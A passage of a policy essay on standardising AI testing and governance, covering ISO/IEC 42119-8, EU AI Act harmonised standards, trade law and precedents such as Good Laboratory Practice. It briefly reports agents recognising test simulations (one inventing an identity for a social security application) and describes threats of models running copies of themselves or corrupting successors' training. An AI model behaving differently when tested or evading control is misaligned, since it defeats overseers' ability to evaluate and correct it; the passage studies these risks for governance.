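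Members agreed that scoring should always be the same, but not that every laboratory should use identical prompts. Apart from scoring, how a test is run depends on its purpose. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to each model, a process called capability elicitation, because a prompt that works poorly for one model reveals little about its abilities.

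This is sensible for tests of dangerous abilities, but it means that one laboratory may score higher than another because it tried harder. The document deals with this partly by having evaluators record each change they make and its effect. They should also use separate questions for practice and for the final result, so that they don't tune their prompts to the questions they will report. As a starting point, the document suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test.

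The document does not cover how to interpret results or build a new test. It also leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. These omissions matter for frontier AI because a developer needs some of these methods to find out whether its model could help a novice make a weapon.

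Members also left open whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough, and what an evaluator with little money should do first. How to test a complete product is also unresolved. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use applications built on models, while much of the research tests models alone. A bank's chatbot may have filters, documents and tools that make it safer or more dangerous than the model inside it. AISI says the network will next work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

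### Singapore's proposed standard

Singapore has also proposed a testing standard to SC 42. The proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), SC 42 was due to discuss it in Singapore on 20–24 April 2026, with more than 250 experts and over 35 national bodies expected. The Singaporean agencies behind the announcement say the project should make results easier to reproduce and compare.

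The project is at an early stage. Voting on the proposal closed in June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body, ISS. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, from Germany's standards body, DIN, gives the start date as 12 September 2025. ISO lists the project as an approved work item at stage 20.00, the beginning of the preparatory stage, and says a working group has prepared a draft. It is due to become a technical specification, not a full international standard. If the usual deadlines run from September 2025, it should be published between March 2027 and September 2028.

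SC 42 has a general document on testing, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which ISO (2025) published in November 2025. It explains how to apply an older series of software testing standards to AI and choose tests according to the risks. Singapore's project would cover only systems that take a written prompt and produce text. This excludes images, which caused most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*. The project's red teaming is also limited to attacks through prompts, which leaves out methods such as tampering with training data.

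BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the proposal on which Britain's standards body invited comments, also says the document will not directly give quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. This lets testers adapt to different products but makes their results less comparable. Suppose one laboratory tries 50 prompts and another tries 5,000, and neither gets a harmful answer. If the prompts were a random sample of what users ask, the first laboratory could rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and the second those above about 0.06%. Real attackers don't choose prompts at random, so both figures may be too low.

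The project could still reduce this problem by requiring laboratories to report how many prompts they used and how they chose them. MLCommons, a contributor, says the draft addresses what makes a benchmark useful and how to keep it relevant as AI improves.

### Is the science ready?

There is a serious case that AI testing is too young to standardise, partly because tests go out of date quickly. A test is "saturated" when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. Google's researchers finished writing the questions for *Humanity's First Exam* in July 2026, and each question had been answered incorrectly by at least one model available at the time. By November, newer models were getting nearly all of them right on a single try. The strictest score still separated the top five models, which scored from 80.5% to 92.4%. Stricter scoring can therefore keep a test useful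 for longer, but perhaps not for as long as it takes a committee to write a standard.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, and one that behaved well only during tests could meet any pass mark for good behaviour. In the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least seven English-language cases in which an agent appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation. One invented an identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while warning that such simulations called for responsible use. It is hard to tell from this whether the agent would have refused a real request. NAAIMES wants evaluators to report any awareness a model expresses, but acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem.

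Failure is also weaker evidence than success. A model that produces a working cyberattack clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have been given a poor prompt or too little computing. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on the strictest measure with minimal reasoning effort and 44.7% with high effort. A laboratory that tested only the minimum setting would have badly underestimated the model. Underestimating a dangerous ability in this way could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

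These problems undermine pass marks most. A pass mark is useful only if scores keep the same meaning as models change and, when the test is meant to rule out a dangerous ability, if a low score shows that the model lacks it. A standard for reporting results depends much less on either condition. It would require laboratories to disclose the protocol, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the uncertainty and any signs that the model recognised the test. With all six answers to each question, a reader could work out every score in the table above, including those the developer would rather not publicise. Governments could then apply their own limits to the same data, if they trusted the laboratory that produced it.

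Canada's government supports fuller reporting. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls good reporting "a prerequisite for informed decision-making, meaningful oversight" and responsible development. AISI describes the Canadian post as a case for maximum transparency that still lets evaluators withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons or details of successful attacks on safeguards. Evaluators can also withhold questions to protect the test itself. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions because developers might otherwise train models on the answers. Outsiders then have to trust more of what the evaluators report, unless an independent laboratory can see the private questions in confidence.

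Reporting rules also have weaknesses. A developer could disclose everything and still choose the protocol that made its model look best, and a reporting standard would not stop it from releasing a dangerous model. Detailed logs and repeated trials cost money, which may exclude small evaluators. Until the science improves, each developer will keep using its own tests. Standardising the reports first would at least show where those tests differ, which a committee would need to know before setting a common threshold.

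## How a voluntary standard becomes binding

In most places, a developer could ignore every standard described so far without breaking a law. In the example of the two laboratories, a certificate deterred cheating only if it was valuable to its holder, and that value has to come from outside the standards committee. Cihon expected it to come from trade rules, regulators and large customers, and insurers and courts can add to it. Most of these groups and rules have power over a developer only once the developer sells something.

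### References in law

The strictest way for legislators to use a standard is to name it in a law and require people to follow it, as many American states do with the National Electrical Code. Legislators then have to decide which edition they mean. If they name one edition, a later revision has no legal effect until they amend the law. If they refer to whichever edition is current, the private committee that writes the standard can change people's legal duties by revising it.

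A law can also refer to a standard more loosely, using it to judge a company's conduct or making compliance with it part of a defence. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required companies that use high-risk systems to have a reasonable risk management programme, and named ISO/IEC 42001 and a NIST framework as guides to what was reasonable. It also offered a defence to companies that followed one of them and had found and corrected their own violation. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

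California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies directly to large developers of frontier AI but requires less of them. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to incorporating national and international standards. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it follows very few. But the state can fine a developer that breaks its published framework, so a promise there to follow a voluntary standard becomes enforceable.

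### Public buyers, private contracts and insurers

A ministry buying an AI system to process benefit claims can require bidders to have ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Companies without a certificate lose the contract, although they have broken no law. In the EU, the ministry must normally also accept bidders who can prove they meet an equivalent standard.

The Agreement on Government Procurement, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, requires its parties to base technical specifications for government purchases on international standards where these exist and are appropriate. The parties include the United States, the EU and Japan, but not China. Governments can exempt purchases they consider essential to national defence.

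Public buyers have less influence over a company's other work. OpenAI and Anthropic launched separate versions of their models for American government customers in 2025. A developer could apply a demanding standard to such a version without changing the rest of its business, just as Larch, the hypothetical company described earlier, limited its certificate to one product.

Private contracts can also make a standard binding. When the bank makes certification a term of its contract with Larch, it can end the contract or claim damages if Larch loses the certificate. Larch may then demand the same of the company that supplies its training data, so one large customer can spread a standard along a supply chain. This depends on bargaining power. A bank can dictate terms to a company with 300 staff, but it may have to accept whatever terms a frontier developer offers. People outside the contract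 usually can't enforce it, even if the product harms them.

An insurer can encourage companies to follow a standard by charging certified companies less. Suppose an insurer expects 2% of uncertified companies to make a €10 million claim each year, and 1.5% of certified ones. The expected annual cost per company is €200,000 without certification and €150,000 with it, so the insurer can offer certified companies a discount of up to €50,000. A company will seek certification for the discount alone only if certification costs less than the discount.

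In the 1890s, fire insurers in the United States had a strong interest in safe electrical goods and helped pay for the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Fires were common enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked, but no comparable history of claims exists for advanced AI, and nobody has shown that certification makes a developer's models safer. Some insurers may prefer not to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

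### Standards in court

Courts can give weight to a standard even if no law or contract mentions it. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. A published standard is evidence of what careful people in the industry do, so a developer that ignored a well-known one would have to explain why.

A defendant who followed the standard can still lose in court. In 1932, in *The T. J. Hooper*, an American appeals court heard a case about two tugs whose barges had sunk in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so they didn't receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the tugs at fault, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

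Hand later expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Suppose a test costing $100,000 would have prevented a 0.5% chance of a $50 million loss. P × L is $250,000, so the developer should have run the test even if no standard required it. This gives companies a reason to do more than a weak standard requires, though estimating P for a new AI system is very hard.

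From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product. If a claimant shows that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company can point to a standard as evidence that it met the requirement, but this does not bar the claim.

Liability is weakest against the largest harms. A developer can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damages would bankrupt it. Victims also have to trace the harm to a particular system, which would be difficult after a cyberattack that used several models, for example.

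### The duty in trade law

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is meant to stop governments from using product rules to keep out foreign goods. It binds the United States, China, the EU and many others. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a mandatory product rule (a "technical regulation") must use the relevant international standards as a basis for it if they exist or are nearly complete.

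Suppose Canada decides to regulate AI in medical scanners, and ISO and IEC have published a suitable testing standard. Canada can't simply invent a different test. If it bases its rule on the standard, and the rule serves one of the aims listed in the agreement, the rule is presumed under Article 2.5 not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another country that complains has to overcome that presumption.

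A government may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as national security, preventing deception, or protecting health, safety and the environment. It could argue, for instance, that a management standard that sets no limit on acceptable risk is a poor way to prevent a biological attack. The agreement's preamble also accepts that countries may protect their essential security interests. Since governments increasingly describe advanced AI as a matter of national security, this exception could cover many of the rules that would matter most for coordination.

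The duty can still constrain governments. In 2002 Peru won a case against the European Community over a rule that allowed sellers to use the name "sardines" for only one species. An international food standard let them sell other species under names such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body found that the Community had not based its rule on this standard, and that Peru had shown the standard to be effective and appropriate.

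A later dispute, over labels for dolphin-safe tuna, helped to settle which organisations' standards count as international. The Appellate Body decided in 2012 that the organisation behind one set of rules was not an international standardising body, because countries could join only by invitation. By this reasoning, an SC 42 standard would probably qualify, since any country's national body can join ISO. The testing guidance from the ten members of NAAIMES, or rules written by an association of AI companies, probably would not. This gives developers and governments a reason to take their rules to ISO and IEC, despite the delays.

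The agreement may not apply to a model that people use over the internet, because it covers goods and excludes services. AI inside a scanner or a car is part of a good, but a chatbot running on a company's own servers looks more like a service. Software that a customer downloads is harder to classify. WTO members have not agreed on the matter, and no ruling has settled it for AI. The EU notified its draft AI Act under the agreement in 2021, which suggests it thought the agreement covered at least part of the law, but a notification doesn't bind other countries to that view.

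If online AI counts as a service, the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services applies instead. Its main provision on international standards only requires WTO members to take them into account when judging whether a country's technical requirements for services are acceptable, which is much weaker than a duty to base rules on them. Management standards may also fall outside the agreement on technical barriers. That agreement covers product characteristics and "related processes and production methods", and the way an entire company assigns responsibility may be too remote from any product to qualify.

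Even where the duty clearly applies, it affects only governments that choose to regulate. A country with no AI safety rules can ignore every ISO standard on the subject without breaching the duty. Enforcement is also weak. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can often leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. The EU and China have joined a substitute arrangement for appeals, but the United States has not.

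### From a Commission request to a presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act uses the most elaborate method of turning standards into something close to law. It sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The EU has divided the work in this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman. Five steps give a standard its legal effect:

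1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, stating which legal requirements the standards must cover.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text, and CEN and CENELEC report on progress every six months.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry. National bodies then normally hold a formal vote on the final text.
4. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the law and its own request, and can refuse to accept it.
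5. If it accepts the standard, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the fifth step creates the presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows the standard is taken to meet the corresponding legal requirements. An annex to each standard lists which clauses match which parts of the law, and the presumption covers only those parts. EU countries and the European Parliament can still object after publication, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

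The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a page of questions and answers, describes the effect of following a cited standard as a shift in the burden of proof. Suppose a company called Larch sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and an authority doubts that its quality management is good enough. If Larch follows the cited standard, the authority has to show that Larch falls short of the law. Otherwise, Larch has to persuade the authority that the system it designed is adequate. Few companies will want that burden, since fines can reach €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

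For some systems, who checks the product also depends on whether the company has applied harmonised standards. A company that makes AI for identifying people from their faces can assess its own product if it has fully applied the relevant standards. Otherwise it has to hire a government-approved outside body. The standards remain voluntary, but a company that rejects them faces higher costs and more legal risk.

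If CEN and CENELEC fail to deliver the standards, the Commission can write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do this but would reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime. Guidance is quicker to produce, but it does not shift the burden of proof as a presumption of conformity does.

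### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the experts began work on requirements that politicians were still negotiating. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the original deadline was April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. The Commission revised its request in June and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

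The second failure can hardly have been a surprise. Euronews (2025) had reported in April that CEN and CENELEC expected the work to "extend into 2026". The drafts still needed editing, assessment by the Commission, consultation and votes, which together would have taken longer than an extension of a few months.

To give priority to the standards the Commission had requested, the standards bodies' technical boards stopped registering unrelated new AI projects on 30 September, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The boards accepted that the market needed some of these projects, but made them wait until the requested standards had completed their public enquiry and the responsible groups had dealt with the comments. European companies that wanted a standard for some other purpose had to wait because of the AI Act.

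CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two further steps the boards took in mid-October to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. A draft that passed its public enquiry could be published without a formal vote.

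*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reports that several key people involved opposed the measures. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and small companies, and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone.

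The objectors had a point about comments, because when the boards skip a formal vote, the committee leaves any comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. The first version could therefore acquire legal effect before the committee had answered objections to it. A company could follow that version and enjoy the presumption of conformity until the next one appeared, unless the Commission found the problems behind those objections during its own assessment.

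The table shows how far the drafts had got by 10 July 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

| Standard | Subject | Stage on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in a formal vote |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In public enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In public enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In public enquiry until 20 August |
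| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |

An enquiry usually takes 12 weeks, so one that began in September would end in late November or December. This left almost no time to publish the standards on bias and data by the end of the year, even without a formal vote. In October, the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed all the requested standards as under development, except the one on quality management.

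By then the EU had changed the law to fit the delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which legislators signed on 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation lists late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among the reasons for the change.

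The Commission had originally proposed a more flexible timetable, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026). The rules for sensitive uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and the rules for products after 12 months, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted to keep a link to the standards, and telecoms companies asked for a full year after the standards were ready. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, preferred fixed dates and suggested the two that legislators adopted. Consumer and civil rights groups opposed the delay.

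The proposal would have let a private committee influence when a public law took effect. Fixed dates prevent that, but they also give companies the longest delay in the proposal even if the standards arrive early. If the standards are late again, the law will still apply, and companies will have to prove compliance without them.

The delay will affect some systems for much longer than 16 months. The European Union confirmed in the same regulation that a company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have an incentive to launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes, including some that might make the system safer. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204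 million, but it carried out no separate impact assessment of the proposal, according to Niestadt.

This history is a reason to doubt that a law can simply take its technical content from a standards committee. The law depended so heavily on the committee that legislators chose to postpone it when the standards were late. Governments that hope to regulate frontier AI through standards would face the same choice with a technology that changes faster.

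The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standards. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for the technology policy group OpenForum Europe.

### EN 18286 and the case of ISO/IEC 42001

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Accounts give different dates for it because approval, publication and citation are separate events. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) reported its publication on 24 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July. The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, in a decision that applies from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. A company that follows EN 18286 can therefore now claim the presumption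 of conformity, although the duties it covers do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

EN 18286 was published 38 months after the Commission requested it and reached the Official Journal almost three months later. It also passed a formal vote, so the objections to skipping that vote do not apply to it. How strong those objections are depends on what happens to the other drafts.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18286* (2025) supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires companies that provide high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The draft, which went to public enquiry, covers a company's strategy for complying with the law, how it designs and tests its systems, its suppliers, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult the people whose fundamental rights a system might affect.

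Much of this resembles ISO/IEC 42001, which several large developers already followed. The European Commission prefers to use international standards, and the Vienna Agreement would have allowed CEN to adopt this one in full. But the Commission objected to its overall purpose and its concept of risk, and asked for a new standard.

The difference is clearest in how the draft of EN 18286 defines quality. There, quality means compliance with the AI Act, including the protection that the Act requires for health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas in ISO 9001, the general quality standard, it includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft, the law sets the objective that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to Larch's managers, so they can't trade people's rights against the company's other goals.

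The draft also refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights for the European view of what these rights are. A committee that included China, the United States and Saudi Arabia would be unlikely to agree on that reference. Some disagreement over standards therefore reflects different laws and political values, and more discussion would not remove it.

The two texts still have a lot in common. The draft takes its definitions of terms such as "audit", "competence" and "corrective action" from ISO's shared vocabulary for management standards, sometimes with small changes. One annex maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and another maps them to those of ISO 9001. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse many of its procedures and records and add what European law requires.

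Worldwide uniformity therefore seems more achievable for vocabulary, record-keeping and testing methods than for which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. That limits what Cihon's proposal can achieve through law.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. If it made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would appear around March 2030.

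The Commission relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. A developer that doesn't sign it has the same legal duties as one that does, and must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting them. The Code therefore matters legally, but it does not shift the burden of proof. According to the 2026 regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act, on the grounds that a document with so little legal effect did not need one.

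This makes the Code less powerful than a harmonised standard but easier to produce and revise. Its drafters finished it in July 2025, less than a year after they started. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so the legal duties behind the Code have some force. The EU therefore has binding duties for frontier AI, and a detailed guide to meeting them, without having used the formal standards system. Parts of the Code could become a standard following a future request, but the experts would have to decide how much of its wording is precise enough to test.

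### Do European rules spread abroad?

Supporters of the EU's approach often argue that its effects will reach beyond Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It can happen when companies apply EU rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several, or when other governments copy the EU's laws. If either happened with AI, one large market could spread a standard around the world without a treaty.

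Bradford's explanation depends partly on whether a company can separate its European business from the rest. A carmaker saves money by building one engine for all its markets. An AI company can often switch a feature off for European users at little cost, so rules about features may affect only those users. Training a separate model for Europe is much more expensive, so rules about how developers train, test and secure a model are more likely to affect customers elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, expected parts of the EU's rules to spread and considered large American technology companies with high-risk systems especially likely to apply them abroad.

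There is some evidence that EU rules and standards have influence outside the EU. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI now uses a single set of procedures for the EU and California. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the AI Act does with high-risk ones. The 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt European standards as national standards, and seven of them, including the British and Turkish bodies, are outside the EU. EN 18286 has therefore become a national standard in countries where the AI Act isn't law, although it gives no presumption of conformity under their laws.

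Each of these examples has another possible explanation. OpenAI's framework may owe as much to California as to the EU. South Korean legislators could have chosen a similar design because they had similar concerns. And a British company is likely to buy EN 18286 mainly because it sells to EU customers, which shows that the EU controls access to its market, not that its rules have spread.

There is also evidence against the effect. In 2024 Meta released AI models that could process images, but did not license them to companies or individuals based in the EU. Bradford's theory treats this kind of market separation as an obstacle to the effect. Meta also refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, and the Commission's list of signatories the following month included no Chinese developer. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that relies on cooperation and has no penalties for companies. The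 American state laws described earlier refer to NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or international standards in general, not to European ones.

The EU's postponement makes the claim harder to test. The high-risk rules aren't yet compulsory in Europe, so compulsion there can't yet be the reason companies follow them abroad. The delay may also have weakened the effect itself. Governments looking for a model to copy have seen the EU rewrite its law before the main part applied, partly because the standards supporting it were missing.

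On present evidence, the effect is most plausible for written safety frameworks and tests of frontier models, where a developer can do the work once and show it to several regulators. Even then, a developer has little reason to follow European rules if it can do without the EU market or keeps its most advanced model for its own use.

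## Whether standards can govern research before anything is sold

Buyers, customs officers and product regulators mostly act when something is sold or transferred, so they have little power over a model that a company has trained but uses only internally.

A developer can use a model internally long before releasing it. OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before the public could, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, says in its post *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise during this period. For example, a model whose goals differed from its developer's might run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor, and a test of the finished product would come too late to prevent either.

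### How the AI Act treats research

The AI Act excludes research in two ways. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service.

It is unclear whether giving a system only to a company's own staff counts as putting it into service. Pistillo argues that it does, because the Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a company that gave its Paris engineers an internal coding agent would come under the Act even if it never sold the agent. The same might be true if the agent ran in California and only the code it wrote reached Paris, because the Act also covers systems whose output is used in the EU.

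On this reading, the company could not claim the research exemption for an agent that also drafted contracts for its lawyers, because research would not be the agent's only purpose. A system used only to design the company's next model would have a better claim, although it might be more dangerous. General-purpose models present a further difficulty because the Act's main clause on scope mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service.

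The EU has more influence over a model that a company intends to sell. Signatories to the Code of Practice must assess such a model's risks throughout its life, including before release. Their report to the AI Office must describe any use of the model to develop other models. It must also outline the techniques and AI systems they plan to use to develop the model further over the next six months.

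The exemptions can also be too narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that they fit current research practices poorly, so some researchers may have legal duties they don't expect. But legislators tend to regulate the supply of AI systems. In July 2026, the European Union banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, but the ban only stops developers from marketing such systems or putting them into service. They can still develop the underlying technical capability.

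A law can govern AI models before they are sold. California's SB 53, for example, explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Trade law does not help govern this internal use, because a model that never leaves its developer is not traded.

### Good Laboratory Practice

Chemical regulators have long had to judge products by experiments they did not see. In the 1970s, American inspectors found that some laboratories, including the large Industrial Bio-Test, had reported careless or invented results. Governments responded with rules for how laboratories work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, produced an international version, the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP).

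According to the OECD, good laboratory practice covers the daily running of a laboratory, from calibrating equipment and handling animals to recording and archiving results. The laboratory writes a plan before each study, puts one scientist in charge and has staff from outside the study check the work. Each participating country has an authority that inspects laboratories and compares some of their reports with the original records. Inspectors from other countries periodically assess that authority.

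Under a 1981 agreement called Mutual Acceptance of Data, a participating country must accept safety data from another if the laboratory followed GLP and the OECD's guidelines for that test. Suppose a laboratory in India tests a pesticide that its maker wants to sell in Germany and Japan. Neither country can demand a repeat merely because an Indian laboratory did the work, but each can still weigh the results differently and refuse to allow the pesticide. The test guidelines are essential because a laboratory could follow GLP while carefully carrying out and recording a badly designed experiment.

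Seven countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa but not China, had fully joined the Mutual Acceptance of Data system by 2020, according to *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, a case study by APEC, a forum of Pacific economies.

Companies put up with the inspections because repeating tests would cost them more. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts the cost of testing a new pesticide at about €21.5 million and assumes that each one is sold in 3.5 world regions on average. From industry surveys, the OECD estimated that without the system companies would have to repeat 35% of the tests in every region after the first. That would add 2.5 × 35% × €21.5 million, or about €18.8 million, per pesticide. For 11 new pesticides a year, the system saves about €207 million annually.

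Savings on other chemicals and on paperwork bring the total to €317.9 million a year. The OECD subtracts €8.4 million for its own costs and those of national delegates, leaving a net saving of €309.5 million. It also estimates that its work spares about 32,700 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed 35%, which nobody can observe while the system exists. At 20%, the saving on pesticides would be about €118 million. The OECD considers its assumption conservative, since regulators would probably reject more of the data if every country used different methods. The calculation leaves out what laboratories spend to follow GLP, although many would have to follow some national version anyway.

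AI developers can't yet save money in this way because few governments require tests of an AI model before its release, whereas a pesticide maker has to satisfy each country's regulator before selling there. If several governments required such tests, developers would have a reason to support a shared system, perhaps more to save weeks than to save money. But even a close copy of GLP wouldn't cover all research. GLP applies only to studies that a company will show to a regulator, so a company doesn't have to follow it when experimenting with a chemical it never tries to sell.

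### Biosafety and functional safety

Biosafety rules apply whether a laboratory sells anything or not. The World Health Organization publishes a biosafety manual that many countries use, and laboratories commonly sort their work into four levels of containment. At the highest level, used for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits or work with sealed cabinets.

Funding is one reason laboratories comply. An American institution that takes money from the National Institutes of Health for recombinant DNA research must follow the agency's rules in all such research, including projects that others pay for. Laboratories also need permission for some work, since American law requires them to register before they hold certain dangerous pathogens. Staff have a personal interest in the rules too, because they would probably be the first to fall ill. Accidents still happen, as in 2004, when workers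 at a Beijing virology institute caught the SARS virus and it spread to people outside.

Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, so a public research funder has little to withhold from them, and their staff would not usually be the first people harmed in an accident. Permission is the most promising of the three incentives for AI governance to copy. For example, a government could require a licence to operate the very large computing clusters that frontier training needs, as it does to hold a pathogen.

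Functional safety, the third precedent, concerns equipment that must work when something goes wrong, such as the system that shuts down a chemical plant. IEC 61508, the general standard for such equipment, sorts safety functions into four levels by how often they may fail. A level 2 shutdown system must fail in fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies, and a level 3 system in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Engineers have to analyse hazards, justify the design and record tests throughout development, because they can't convincingly reconstruct this evidence afterwards.

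The standard therefore affects work done years before a sale, but the incentive still comes from the eventual customer or regulator. Cihon reports that nuclear regulators refer to a standard derived from this one. According to an employee Cihon consulted, every team at one developer of self-driving technology had a safety strategy that cited the standard. Cihon acknowledges that functional safety standards do not apply directly to cutting-edge research, though new ones could build on them.

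Developers of AI for cars already face this kind of pressure. Developers of general-purpose models mostly do not, and they would find the method hard to apply. An engineer can define failure for a shutdown system, but nobody can list every dangerous thing a general-purpose model might do, or say how often it would do each one.

### What a research standard could require

Cihon sketches a research standard that begins with a checklist, on which researchers would record, before starting a project, what the system should do, how they will make it robust and how they will check its behaviour. Training software could display the checklist before each run. Later standards would sort projects by risk and set precautions for each class. Outside certifiers would check compliance, perhaps by monitoring researchers' large-scale use of computing hardware in real time.

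A standard written today could be more specific:

- Tests during training. The developer would test checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model, at agreed intervals instead of waiting for the final one.
- Security. Protection would begin with the first valuable checkpoint, since a thief has no need to wait for a release.
- Records of internal use. A log would show which people and AI agents used each model, for what tasks and with what permissions.
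- Limits on AI systems that carry out AI research. The standard could say which changes to a successor's training need a person's approval, and how much computing power agents may use unsupervised.
- Incident reports between laboratories. Developers would share a definition of a serious incident, a deadline for reporting it and a confidential channel, so that others could look for the same fault.

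Outsiders would need access to laboratories to check most of this, and American companies have begun to accept the idea. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are also to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by the end of January 2027.

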